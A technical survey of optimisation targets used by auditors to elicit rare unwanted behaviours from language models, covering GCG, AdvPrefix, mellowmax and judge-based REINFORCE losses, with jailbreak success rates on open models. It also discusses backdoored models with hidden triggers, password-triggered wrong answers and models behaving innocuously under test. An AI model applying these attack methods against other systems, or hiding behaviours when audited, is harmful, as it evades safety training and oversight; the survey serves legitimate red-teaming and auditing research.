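# Choosing optimisation targets to elicit rare behaviours from language models

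## What an optimisation target is and what makes a behaviour rare

Developers test language models before release for unwanted behaviours, such as encouraging self-harm or planting flaws in code. Some of these behaviours are so rare that ordinary tests miss them. An auditor can search for a rare behaviour by trying many prompts, drawing many responses or altering the internal state of the model being tested, called the audited model. The auditor needs a number to rank these attempts. This number is the optimisation target, which the auditor tries to raise or lower to bring out the behaviour.

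Developers have to search for rare behaviours because evaluations cover far fewer queries than deployment does. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If a behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing per query, a service that answers a million queries a day will show it about once a day, while a test of a thousand queries has roughly one chance in a thousand of catching it. An estimate of the rate is useful, but Skapars and Manino (2026) argue in *BLOOM-WILT* that developers get more from actual examples, which they can inspect for a cause, train the model against, or use to harden a monitor.

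### Tokens, activations and directions

In the ETH Zürich thesis *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) used answering in German as a test behaviour. It is a convenient running example because it is harmless and anyone can check it. Suppose a model nearly always answers English questions in English but occasionally answers in German.

The model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities: p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), where z_i is the logit of token i. For a question about Vienna, "The" might get a logit of 9 and the German article "Die" a logit of 2, which makes "The" about 1,100 times as likely to open the reply. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats. Under greedy decoding it always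 picks the most likely token, so the same prompt always gets the same reply. Under sampling it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt gives different outputs on different runs, as the tutorial *Generative Pre-Trained Transformers (GPT)* explains for the early model GPT-2. If it draws "Die", German words become likely for the rest of the reply.

A language model turns a prompt into logits through a stack of layers. At every token position it holds a vector of numbers, the activation, and each layer adds to this vector twice. An attention step brings in information from other positions, and then a small network, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. Akar writes this, without a normalisation step, as h̃ = h + attn(h), followed by h_next = h̃ + mlp(h̃). Because the activation is a running sum, a vector added at layer 10 carries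 through to every later layer.

Researchers often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. This is called the linear representation hypothesis, and Akar assumes it too. To estimate a German direction v, one runs the model on German texts and their English counterparts, averages the activations for each set, and subtracts the English average from the German one. To use v as a steering vector, one replaces the activation h with h + αv while the model runs. A positive α pushes the model towards German, and a negative α pushes it away.

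Probes only read activations. A probe is usually a linear classifier. From activations with the labels "German" and "English", training finds weights w such that σ(w·h), a number between 0 and 1, tells the two apart; *EasySteer* (2025) gives this standard form. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels, a contrast that *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) also draws. An SAE rewrites the activation h as a much longer list f, in which most entries are zero, and has to rebuild h from that list:

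f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec f,

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of f is an SAE latent. With luck one latent is active on German text and on little else, though somebody has to work out after training what it stands for. Every latent also has a direction of its own, the matching column of W_dec, and can therefore serve as a steering vector.

### What to vary, what to score, how to search

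Papers on elicitation tend to go by the name of one method, and the name bundles together separate decisions.

The auditor has to decide what to vary, and most work varies the prompt. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define this version formally in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*. Given a rubric r that returns 1 if a conversation shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, the task is to find inputs for which r = 1 or, more generally, a distribution of prompts that yields such inputs with high probability. What Skapars and Manino call output-side methods change how the program samples the response. One can also vary the activations by adding a steering vector, but the German reply then comes from an altered model, and a further step is needed to infer anything about the original. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) do this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output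 Distributions* by reweighting samples from a steered model to estimate probabilities for the unsteered one.

What to score is a separate decision. Four kinds of optimisation target are in use.

| Kind | What goes into the score | For answers in German |
|---|---|---|
| Token target | Probabilities or logits of chosen output tokens | The probability that the reply opens with "Die" |
| Judged-response target | A rating of complete sampled responses against a description | A second model's rating of how far the reply is in German |
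| Contrast target | The difference between two output distributions | How much likelier a reply is when the model also has an instruction to write German |
| Internal target | The audited model's activations | How far the activation points along the German direction |

A direction can be used either to change the model or to score prompts, which causes much confusion. For example, adding the German direction to the activations changes the model. Searching for a prompt whose activations already point in that direction uses it as a score and leaves the model unchanged.

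Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is a search procedure that edits a short string of tokens inside the prompt. With twenty positions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are two million possible single-token swaps, far too many to try at every step. GCG therefore uses the gradient of the score with respect to the current tokens' vectors to shortlist swaps that look promising at each position. It draws a batch of candidates, each with one random swap from that shortlist, runs the model on all of them, keeps the best and repeats the process. Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO) is a GCG-style search with a penalty for unnatural text. Both need the model's weights and a score with a usable gradient, which a judge's rating of sampled text does not normally provide.

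Other procedures don't use gradients. Beam search extends several partial texts at once, taking candidate tokens from a language model's own predictions and keeping the highest-scoring texts. In rewriting by another model, the auditing model drafts a new approach from earlier conversations and their scores. Reinforcement learning trains the prompt-writing model itself. In Huang and colleagues' version, the model writes a group of prompts, each prompt receives a reward r based on the rubric, and training makes a prompt more or less likely according to (r − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation. With a few thousand queries, their method reached average success rates of 45%, 19% and 77% on three tasks where fixed test sets found few failures or none. The formula has a weakness for very rare behaviours, because if every prompt in the group fails, every r equals μ and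 the group gives no training signal.

The simplest procedure is repeated sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the best. It is a stronger baseline than it sounds. Skapars and Manino gave several methods the same computing time to elicit self-harm encouragement from Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. A judge rated how strongly the behaviour was present, and the mean rating was 51.0% for repeated sampling over eight rounds, 31.7% for a beam search over the auditor's message and 66.2% for rewriting. These differences may not come from the search procedure alone, because the beam search ranked candidates by the probability of a response that shows the behaviour, while rewriting used the judge's own ratings. Akar's design better isolates the effect of the score by keeping GCG's token swaps and changing only the score, from the probability of a chosen string to a distance between activations.

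### Two senses of rare

Jones and colleagues define the elicitation probability p(x) of a prompt x as the probability that a response sampled for x shows the behaviour. A behaviour can be rare because p(x) is high for very few prompts, or because it is low for all of them.

Suppose model A always answers in German when the prompt contains a certain phrase, which happens in one prompt out of 10,000, and never otherwise. Model B answers any prompt in German with probability 1/10,000. Counting German replies in ordinary traffic will not distinguish the models, because each gives one per 10,000 queries on average and has about a 63% chance of giving at least one over 10,000 random prompts. If both are instead asked a single question without the phrase 10,000 times, model B still has about a 63% chance of answering in German at least once, but model A never will. The share of prompts for which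 p(x), the probability of a German reply to prompt x, is above one half is 1 in 10,000 for A and zero for B. This share is an instance of what Jones and colleagues call the behaviour frequency.

The phrase in model A is a trigger, an input condition under which a model shows a behaviour it otherwise withholds. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for finding such inputs, includes models that give wrong answers to science questions when a password is present or when a system log indicates an audit. Resampling an ordinary prompt won't elicit this behaviour, so the auditor has to vary the input. Llama-3.1-8B is a real counterpart to model B. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful queries to it, and it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them under greedy decoding, and to 74.0% at least once in 10,000 samples. Most models probably mix the two patterns. In the same experiments,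 innocent rewording of a query could change its probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

In both cases, checking single responses for the behaviour gives a search little guidance, because the result is "no" for nearly every attempt. A graded score, such as the probability that the first token is "Die", can work better. That probability might rise from one in a billion to one in a million as a prompt gets closer to model A's trigger phrase, and a search could follow the increase long before any German appears. But if the model learned to react only to the exact phrase, the score stays flat for prompts that are merely close to it.

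### "Eliciting bad contexts"

The problem is hardest when a model's good behaviour under test is part of the difficulty. In *Eliciting bad contexts*, Irving, Bloom and Korbak (2025) suppose that a model behaves innocuously in context A but in some sense "knows" of a related context B in which it would behave maliciously, say by inserting a backdoor into code. They mean that the model would tell us about B if it were honest. The task is to produce B, given A.

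They find the problem "frustratingly concrete", since the goal is just to find a string. Success is also easy to confirm by running the model on a candidate string and reading the output, which requires no access to the model's internals. This makes the task potentially easier than eliciting latent knowledge, the general problem of getting a model to report what it knows, which has no such ready check. But they presume that finding the string would need a white-box method, one that uses weights or activations. Bloom suggests first locating an internal representation of the hidden behaviour, then looking for text that activates it, either by recording activations over a large body of natural inputs or by optimising an input directly. They wrote in January 2025 that none of these approaches worked yet. AISI's *Interpretability*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, takes up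 the same problem and asks whether direct optimisation extends to SAE latents and steering vectors. Graham and colleagues, including Bloom, have tried it for SAE latents.

The case for using internals is weak for model B's kind of rarity, as the gains from rewriting and repeated sampling show. For a model that withholds a behaviour, the case rests on the argument that the information about B is inside the model but the model's outputs in context A do not reveal it. One commenter on the post doubted that the model contains this information, arguing that a model is unlikely to have a ready-made list of situations in which it would misbehave and would have to reason its way to a decision in each. The commenter proposed searching for scenarios that the model finds believable, that lead it to reason coherently, and that end in bad behaviour. The authors had conceded a related point in the post,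 that constructing a whole bad context may be harder for a model than knowing that one exists, but they expect that solving the cases without this difficulty would remove much of the risk.

A more damaging objection in the comments is that enough optimisation over the input can make a language model say almost anything. The commenter cites a scaling result in which controlling the input vector at a single position is enough to dictate about 124 output tokens, with a 50% success rate. If so, every model, even a well-aligned one, will behave badly in some contexts, so no model can meet the standard that "no context leads to bad behaviour".

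Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, proved much of this. In most current models a layer has the form g(x) = x + f(LN(x)), where LN is a normalisation step with bounded output, so f(LN(x)) is bounded too. For any output y, the map that sends x to y − f(LN(x)) takes a large enough ball into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the map therefore has a fixed point x, which satisfies g(x) = y. The same argument works for whole sequences and for stacks of layers, so for any sequence of final vectors there is a sequence of input vectors that produces it. They used gradient descent to find such inputs on GPT-2 for 45 sequences of words, 25 of them random.

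However, users type tokens and cannot choose vectors freely, and the model feeds its own output back in as it writes. Jiang and Haghtalab say that their theorems do not carry over directly to this setting, and they prove that with feedback the model cannot produce some pairs of successive output vectors. This does not rule out any particular text, because many vectors decode to the same token. Even if a suitable input exists, though, people may not be able to find it. For ordinary prompts, the objection therefore rests more on the record of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) than on a theorem, and that record is strong enough to take the objection seriously.

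Irving, Bloom and Korbak had anticipated this objection. They wrote that jailbreaks may always cause bad outputs, even in a model that is "not misbehaving" in some sense, and that there is still a sensible notion of bad contexts that are not jailbreaks, though it is subtler to define. The objector offered a definition based on outputs, under which the worry is a model that keeps producing bad text and does not veer back. Irving, Bloom and Korbak replied that this is part of the definition but incomplete, because a strong jailbreak could make a harmless model do the same. They care whether the model would end up there "of its own accord", under inputs that no adversary chose, and would combine a condition on the input with a condition on the output. Another commenter suggested a simple input condition, which is to search only among plausible texts, as measured by how well a language model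 predicts them.

### Four tests of a finding

This exchange, together with the uses that developers have for examples, yields four tests for anything a search turns up.

The behaviour has to appear in complete responses from the unaltered audited model, and a high score on the optimisation target does not guarantee that it will. For example, "Die" can start a German sentence or an English one about die casting, so a search that raises the probability of "Die" to 100% may never produce any German. Confirming that the behaviour is present requires a rubric or a judge that reads the whole response.

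Whichever the search manipulated, the input or the output, has to be plausible. For inputs, Graham and colleagues use cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the tokens of the text. They found that negative cross-entropy correlated at 0.94 with human ratings of fluency on a subset of examples. Very low cross-entropy is also suspect, since it often comes from one word repeated over and over. For outputs, Skapars and Manino compute the probability that the unaltered model gives each token of its own response. The choice of average matters because the geometric mean is more sensitive than the arithmetic mean to a token the model would almost never have produced. If nine tokens out of ten have probability 0.9 and the tenth has probability one in a million, the arithmetic mean is 0.81 and the geometric mean is 0.23.

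A finding should also be specific to the behaviour. The prompt "Answer in German" passes the tests of presence and plausibility but reveals only that the model follows instructions. Skapars and Manino therefore tell their judge to lower a conversation's score when the auditor directly asks for the behaviour. Other shortcuts are less obvious. In one ContextBench story task, the search had to edit a sentence so that experts would find a politician's healthcare plan "rash" rather than "sound". It succeeded by filling the sentence with medical symptoms, which made "rash" likely in the sense of a skin condition. Graham and colleagues keep some such results because a shortcut sometimes reveals what an SAE latent actually responds to. They pick out the informative ones by hand, which is slow and relies on judgement.

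Finally, the findings have to be varied. One German reply, or fifty copies of it, gives a developer little to train against and shows little about how widely the behaviour extends. Optimisation discourages variety, because a search that has found one high-scoring result can keep scoring well by repeating it. When Huang and colleagues first extended their reinforcement learning to several turns, the prompt-writing model produced the same message at each turn and the audited model repeated its replies. The researchers added a penalty for overlapping wording between consecutive turns, and had the prompt-writing model state a strategy before each message so that it would explore more widely.

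Doing better on one test can mean doing worse on another, and combining them into one number can hide a failure. Skapars and Manino average presence and output probability into a single score, on which repeated sampling gets 39.3%. A response that fully shows the behaviour would score about 50% even if the unaltered model would almost never give it. To guard against this, Skapars and Manino first discard settings whose output probability is more than three points below that of repeated sampling, then choose the remaining setting with the most behaviour.

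## Scoring the probability of chosen words

The simplest optimisation target is the probability that the audited model replies with a string the auditor chose in advance. For example, an auditor who wants the model to reply in German might pick the sentence "Die Hauptstadt von Österreich ist Wien" and search for prompts that make it more likely. The auditor can calculate this target from probabilities the model already computes, without sampling responses or using a judge.

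### The string loss and the logit difference

Let x be the prompt and y₁, …, y_H the tokens of the chosen string. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG with this loss, the cross-entropy of the string:

L(x) = −log p(y | x) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁).

The loss is zero when the string is certain and grows as the string becomes less likely. It takes little compute because the token at each position is known in advance, so the program can run the prompt and string through the model and get all H probabilities in one pass.

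Logits vary continuously with the prompt's vectors, so this loss, unlike a yes/no verdict, responds to changes too small to alter any word of the reply. It also responds when the wanted token is very rare. *Straight to the Gradient* (2021) gives the derivatives for one token. For the wanted token's logit, the derivative is p − 1, where p is that token's probability. For every other logit, it is the probability of that logit's token. When p is one in a billion, p − 1 is almost exactly −1, whereas the derivative of the plain probability, p(1 − p), is about one in a billion. For a single token, the loss and the plain probability point the search the same way, but the plain probability's tiny derivatives vanish in rounding and have a negligible effect when a search adds up scores over several prompts.

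The logit difference is simpler still: the logit of a wanted token minus that of an unwanted one. With the earlier logits of 2 for "Die" and 9 for "The", it is −7. The softmax denominator cancels, so the difference equals log(p_wanted / p_unwanted), and its derivative is +1 for the first logit and −1 for the second wherever the search happens to be. It is closely related to cross-entropy, which *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) rewrites for wanted token k as

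−log p_k = log(1 + Σ_{j≠k} exp(z_j − z_k)).

Cross-entropy compares the target token with every other token, whereas the logit difference compares it with only one. A search can therefore improve the logit difference while the target token remains unlikely. Suppose a search raises the logit of "Die" from 2 to 5 and lowers that of "The" from 9 to 1, while the logit of "I" rises to 12. The difference between "Die" and "The" improves from −7 to +4, but the probability of "Die" is still about one in 1,100.

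One remedy is to compare the wanted token with whichever unwanted token currently ranks highest. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, do this to get a score from a judge model. They take the log-probability of the most likely "yes" token, subtract that of the most likely non-"yes" token, and squash the result to between 0 and 1. The score exceeds one half exactly when "yes" is the judge's most likely answer.

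Zou and colleagues showed that a search can make real progress on the string loss. They took 100 harmful strings from a collection whose strings average 16 tokens, and tried to make two open chat models output each one exactly. Their search succeeded on 88% of the strings with Vicuna-7B and 57% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt, an older search.

### How the string and the behaviour come apart

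An auditor rarely cares about one exact string. Suppose a behaviour can appear in 10,000 wordings, each with a probability of one in a million. The model then shows the behaviour 1% of the time, but a target built from one wording measures only that wording's probability. The two probabilities can move in opposite directions. If a new prompt doubles the probability of the chosen wording and halves all the others, the loss falls from 13.8 to 13.1 while the behaviour drops to about 0.5%. If the prompt instead multiplies the others by ten and leaves the chosen wording unchanged, the behaviour rises to about 10% but the loss stays the same.

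Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, write down the loss one would want instead:

−log Σ_{y∈Y} p(y | x),

where Y is the set of all responses that show the behaviour. The sum sits inside the logarithm, so it is enough for some of the wordings to become likely. (Adding up 10,000 separate string losses would demand that all of them become likely at once, which is impossible.) But Y is far too large to enumerate.

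Zou and colleagues compromised by scoring only the opening of the response. They chose an agreement such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request, hoping that a model that had begun to comply would continue. The probability of an opening is the sum of the probabilities of all responses that begin with it, so it covers many wordings. They included the restatement because "Sure" alone is too easy to elicit, for example with a prompt that changes the subject and asks for a joke.

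The compromise has two weak points, which show up when one splits the probability of the behaviour B by whether the response starts with the string s:

P(B) = P(s) · P(B | s) + P(not s) · P(B | not s).

A token target measures only P(s), so it is a poor guide if P(B | s) is low or if most of the behaviour occurs in responses that start differently.

P(B | s) can be low. For example, a reply can begin "Die Hauptstadt von Österreich" and continue in English, "is how a German speaker would put it". In one of Geisler and colleagues' examples, GCG raised the chance of the chosen opening above 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, a small open model from Google, but the model then completed the reply harmlessly. Llama-2 often did the same in the 2023 Trojan Detection Competition, a contest in eliciting hidden and forbidden outputs. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson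 and Sklar, 2024) describes replies that agreed to a request, and even began to carry it out, before turning into a refusal. Penalising words that typically begin this reversal helped only slightly.

Zhu and colleagues measured how common this is. They ran GCG with the standard opening on four models, labelled 800 responses by hand and found that roughly 90% of the attempts failed on each model. Llama-2 mostly refused outright, while Gemma-2 rarely refused and instead stopped after the opening or wrote something sarcastic or irrelevant. Across the models, a lower final loss went with fewer refusals but more of these empty or evasive answers, and the failure rate stayed above 80%.

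A weak search could have explained some of this, so Zhu and colleagues removed the search. They wrote the opening into the model's reply themselves, a technique called prefilling, and let the model continue, which is equivalent to a loss of zero. Refusals disappeared, but success was not much higher than with GCG. A better search could not have fixed this, because the fault lay in the target. Automatic judges had partly hidden the problem by overestimating success. On Gemma-2, human labels gave a success rate of 10%, while existing judges put it as high as nearly 40%.

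The mismatch also occurs in models that don't write from left to right. *GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM* (2026) reports tests on LLaDA, which fills in masked tokens instead. In the most successful variant, 11% of runs found a working prompt at some point but did not end with one.

The other weakness is that the audited model may hardly ever use the chosen string. Llama-3 tends to begin its answers with "Here" and seldom with "Sure". When Zhu and colleagues dropped "Sure" from the standard opening, GCG reached a lower loss on Llama-3, and success rates stayed level or rose slightly. Invisible characters can matter more than words. Some models normally start a reply with a whitespace token, and if the string omits it, the search has to overcome that tendency too. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found that omitting the token can cut GCG's success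 rate on Llama-2 by 28%. The text looks the same on screen either way, so they advise comparing the string with the model's real output token by token.

A failed search with a fixed string is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour is absent, and weaker still if the developer trained the model against the same string. Beyer and colleagues cite R2D2, a model trained to withstand GCG. It is fairly robust to other searches that use the standard strings, but remains vulnerable to prompts rewritten by another model.

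### AdvPrefix and what replaced it

Zhu and colleagues kept the string loss but changed the target string. Their method, AdvPrefix, collects candidate openings of various lengths for each request and each audited model, mostly drafted by models without safety training. It then ranks the candidates by two quantities, one for each of the two weak points.

Each candidate opening gets two scores. The first is the prefilled success rate. The audited model completes the candidate 25 times, and a judge counts how often the result shows the behaviour in full. This rate only estimates P(B | s), because the prompt that will eventually produce the opening does not exist yet and a hand-written one stands in for it. The second score is the candidate's loss under the starting prompt, which indicates how far the search has to go. Improving one score tends to worsen the other, since a longer opening makes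 the full behaviour more likely but is harder to elicit. Straznickas and colleagues encountered the same trade-off in the competition.

AdvPrefix scores an opening as 20 · log(success rate) − loss. An opening with a success rate of 20% and a loss of 10 scores about −42, while one with a success rate of 80% and a loss of 30 scores about −34. The second ranks higher although it is initially e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, times less likely. With a weight of 1, the score would be the log of P(s) · P(B | s) under the starting prompt, and the first opening would rank much higher. Zhu and colleagues tuned the weight on held-out data. A large weight makes sense if the search can raise P(s) a lot but P(B | s) only a little.

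The method can also use several openings at once, with the loss −log Σ p(s | x), where the sum runs over the chosen openings. No opening should be the beginning of another, because the sum would then count some responses twice.

In the following comparison GCG wrote an entire 40-token prompt, and only the opening it aimed for changed.

| Audited model | Success with the standard opening | Success with an AdvPrefix opening |
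|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 42.1% | 72.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.1% | 79.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.0% | 58.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.4% | 51.2% |

The same judge helped to choose the openings and scored the results, which could have inflated the measured gains. But three other judges also found gains on all four models, and each put the new success rate on Llama-3 above 80%. Stronger evidence comes from a test in which GCG could append 40 tokens to the request rather than 20. Success on Llama-3 rose from 12.8% to 16.4% with the standard opening and from 54.6% to 69.7% with a selected one, so the extra optimisation helped mainly when the target was well chosen. Even so, more than a third of the replies from Gemma-2 in the table's setting were evasive or off the point.

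AdvPrefix is no longer the best target for this purpose. Some later methods change the string during the search, as *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) does using responses sampled from the audited model. Others, such as *TAO-Attack* (2026), add a second stage that penalises empty compliance. Geisler and colleagues instead drop the string and score what the model actually writes. On a version of Llama-3 with a strong added defence, they report success rates of 14% for AdvPrefix strings and 50% for their own method, though their main table gives the 50% only for requests that had already succeeded on the undefended model. *NonTextual Target Attack* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared methods at their default settings on five models. Success rates averaged 41% for GCG with the standard string, 74% for AdvPrefix and 97% for a target with no fixed text.

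Geisler and colleagues call the fixed-string loss inconsistent, meaning that a better score does not guarantee more of the behaviour. Beyer and colleagues agree and want the field to optimise more directly for success, but concede that a fully consistent loss may not be feasible for models that generate text.

### Forcing an exact string

The choice of loss still matters when the searcher wants an exact string. *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (NeurIPS, 2023) describes the 2023 competition, which had one track of this kind and another for eliciting undesirable behaviour from a safety-trained model. For the exact-string track, the organisers trained a model to produce 100 malicious strings, each in response to ten secret triggers. Entrants knew all the strings but only a fifth of the triggers, and had to find inputs that produced each string under greedy decoding.

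Straznickas and colleagues began with the usual loss, which sums −log p over the tokens of the target string. Doubling any token's probability lowers this loss by the same amount, so raising one token from 0.45 to 0.9 counts as much as raising another from 0.01 to 0.02, even if the first was already the model's top choice and the second is far from it. But greedy decoding outputs the string only if every token is the top choice at its position.

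Suppose that, for a string of ten tokens, candidate prompt A gives every token a probability of 0.6, while candidate prompt B gives nine of them 0.99 and the tenth 0.01. The summed loss is 5.1 for A and 4.7 for B, so the search keeps B. But A is certain to produce the string under greedy decoding, and B almost certainly fails at the tenth token.

Scoring only the least likely token would put A ahead. A hard maximum has a drawback of its own, however, because its gradient ignores every token but the worst. The team used a softened maximum called mellowmax:

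mm_ω(ℓ₁, …, ℓ_n) = (1/ω) · log((1/n) Σᵢ exp(ω ℓᵢ)), with ℓᵢ = −log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁).

As ω approaches zero this becomes the ordinary average, and as ω grows it approaches the maximum. In between, each token's loss has a weight proportional to exp(ωℓᵢ), so the objective gives most weight to the tokens where the model is most likely to depart from the chosen words, but still counts the rest. With ω = 1, prompt A scores 0.5 and prompt B scores 2.4, which ranks them correctly. The tenth token of B has about 92% of the weight.

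Straznickas and colleagues wrote that the new loss "dramatically increased" the performance of their search. When a reader asked for data, they ran a small test and posted the result in the comments under *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* on the forum LessWrong. They tried to force 80 strings from four starting points each, with at most 50 steps per run. The share of successful runs rose from under one in eight to over one in five. They cautioned that any unusual loss might have beaten the ordinary one, because the organisers had trained the models to resist GCG with the ordinary loss, and that the task may have been just hard enough for improvements to look large. They recalled similar gains on Llama-2, which had no such training, but gave no numbers. Separately, tuning GCG's other settings cut the average time to force a string from 120 seconds to 17.

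The advantage also depends on greedy decoding. If the program samples its tokens, the chance of producing the string is the product of the token probabilities, which is what the ordinary loss measures. Prompt A then yields the string 0.6% of the time and prompt B 0.9%, so B is the better prompt.

### When a token target is good enough

A string s is a good stand-in for a behaviour B when each nearly always occurs with the other, so that P(B | s) and P(s | B) are both close to 1. Short, distinctive outputs come closest to this, such as a password that the model must not reveal, a particular shell command, the letter of a multiple-choice answer or a one-word verdict. A single word can still mislead if it has two senses, as "rash" did in the ContextBench story task.

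Scoring chosen words works less well for answering in German, because a German reply may open with "Die", "Der", "Wien" or hundreds of other tokens. If one in ten German replies opens with "Die", scoring only that token misses the other nine, and scoring a set of common German openings would work better. The method works worst for behaviours such as encouraging self-harm, which depend on what the whole response says.

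An auditor can check both conditions before running a search. Prefilling the string and reading some completions gives a rough estimate of P(B | s). Estimating P(s | B) requires examples of the behaviour, perhaps from a related model, to see how many contain the string. If P(B | s) is low, the auditor can use a longer or more specific string. If P(s | B) is low, the auditor can use several strings instead of one. If neither change helps, the auditor has to score complete responses.

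Even a string that defines the behaviour perfectly gives no information about which input normally causes it. Straznickas and colleagues forced all 100 of the competition's strings, but no team identified the triggers the organisers had planted.

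## Scoring whole responses with a judge

When no string stands in well for a behaviour, the auditor can rate what the audited model actually writes. The auditor samples responses y to a prompt x, a judge gives each a score S(x, y), and the optimisation target is the average score over everything the model might have written:

J(x) = E_{y∼p(·|x)}[S(x, y)] = Σ_y p(y | x) · S(x, y).

If the judge gives 1 to responses that show the behaviour and 0 to the rest, J(x) is the probability of the behaviour, summed over every possible wording. Zhu and colleagues wrote down this sum but could not enumerate its terms. Sampling estimates it without a list of the wordings.

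With a graded judge, the target reflects both how often the behaviour occurs and how fully. On a scale from 0 to 1, a prompt that always produces a partial version of the behaviour might average 0.5, the same as a prompt that produces the full behaviour half the time and none of it otherwise. An auditor who cares about the second kind of prompt should use a strict rubric or a threshold.

### Getting a gradient without differentiating the judge

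GCG needs a score with a usable gradient. A judge's rating has none, because the judge reads only the finished text, whose discrete tokens are sampled at random.

The policy gradient, a standard tool of reinforcement learning, moves the derivative from the score to the probabilities. Treating each response's score as fixed, and using ∇p = p · ∇log p,

∇J(x) = Σ_y S(y) · ∇p(y | x) = E_{y∼p(·|x)}[S(y) · ∇log p(y | x)].

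The judge now contributes only a number. The only derivative left is that of the response's log-probability, which is the negative of the string loss from the previous section. A policy gradient is therefore a sum of ordinary string gradients for responses the model generates, each weighted by the judge's score.

Used directly, this estimate is noisy, and if all scores are positive it pushes up the probability of every sampled response. The usual correction subtracts from each score the average score of the other samples. Suppose the judge scores four replies to the question about Vienna on whether they are in German, and gives them 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The weights become +0.8 for the German reply and about −0.27 for each of the others, so the search makes the German reply more likely and the English ones less likely. The subtraction does not bias the gradient, because ∇log p averages to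 zero over the model's own responses.

An auditor can use the same identity to train a prompt-writing model with parameters θ instead of editing a single prompt. The gradient is then E[S · ∇log π_θ(x)], where π_θ(x) is the probability that the prompt-writing model produces the prompt x. Estimating this gradient doesn't require differentiating the audited model, so sampling its responses through an ordinary interface is enough.

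### REINFORCE inside GCG

Geisler and colleagues used this objective in GCG and named the method after REINFORCE, the policy-gradient algorithm behind it. Early in a search on a safety-trained model, nearly every sample is a refusal, so they supplemented random sampling with chosen responses. Each step uses up to four responses: the standard agreeable opening, one random sample, the greedy response and, once the search has found any harmful responses, the most likely of those. This biases the estimate of J(x) but gives the search something to move towards. The method reduces to ordinary GCG if the opening is the only response used and is given a score of 1.

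When all the responses score the same, their weights are zero. Geisler and colleagues avoid this by adding, in effect, one imaginary response with a score of 0.1 to the average. If four real responses all score 0, each gets a weight of −0.025, and the search moves away from all of them. If all four score 1, each gets a weight of +0.225.

They tested the objective on 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and counted a success when the judge classified the greedy response as harmful. They also used the objective in projected gradient descent (PGD), a search that moves through continuous mixtures of tokens and rounds them to real tokens.

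| Audited model | GCG, fixed string | GCG, judge | PGD, fixed string | PGD, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The new objective raised GCG's success rate from 2% to 23% on a version of Llama 3 with a defence called circuit breakers. The same judge guided the GCG search and scored its results, which could overstate the improvement. The PGD runs used a different judge during the search, and success rates still rose on every model, though only slightly on Llama 2. Exploiting one judge is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain.

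In the log of one run on Llama 3, a random sample was harmful at step 7 and the greedy response was harmful at step 17. The loss on the fixed standard opening fell at first, but rose again after the greedy response became harmful, as the search moved towards a different answer.

In ablation tests, adding a random sample to the fixed string left success on Llama 3 near 35%. Adding the most likely harmful response raised it to 56%, and adding the greedy response as well raised it to 73%. The gradient mattered less than the choice among candidates. When the judge-based loss picked the winner at each step, swaps shortlisted by the old string gradient did about as well as swaps shortlisted by the new one, and even random swaps beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin. Geisler and colleagues suspect this is because GCG tries 512 candidates per step, enough to include good ones whatever the shortlist.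 This is encouraging for an auditor without access to gradients, although the loss that ranks the candidates still requires the model's probabilities.

### Investigator agents

Searching from scratch for every behaviour takes a lot of compute. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) instead trained one model, the investigator, to take any behaviour of a given type as input and write prompts that elicit it. They mainly audited Llama-3.1 8B.

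They began with strings. Given a response y, the investigator p_θ(x | y) should write prompts x that make the audited model m likely to produce y. The training objective has three terms:

E[log p_m(y | x)] + β₁ · E[−log p_θ(x | y)] − β₂ · E[−log p_m(x)].

The first term rewards elicitation. The second, the entropy of the investigator's prompts, rewards variety. The third keeps prompts fluent by penalising those to which the audited model assigns low probability. With both weights at 1, the objective equals log p_m(y) minus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, from the investigator's prompts to p_m(x | y). The best possible investigator would therefore sample prompts from p_m(x | y), the distribution Bayes' rule gives for prompts that led to response y, if prompts follow the model's own distribution of text. This comes close to what Irving,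 Bloom and Korbak wanted, contexts that bring out a behaviour without being adversarial nonsense.

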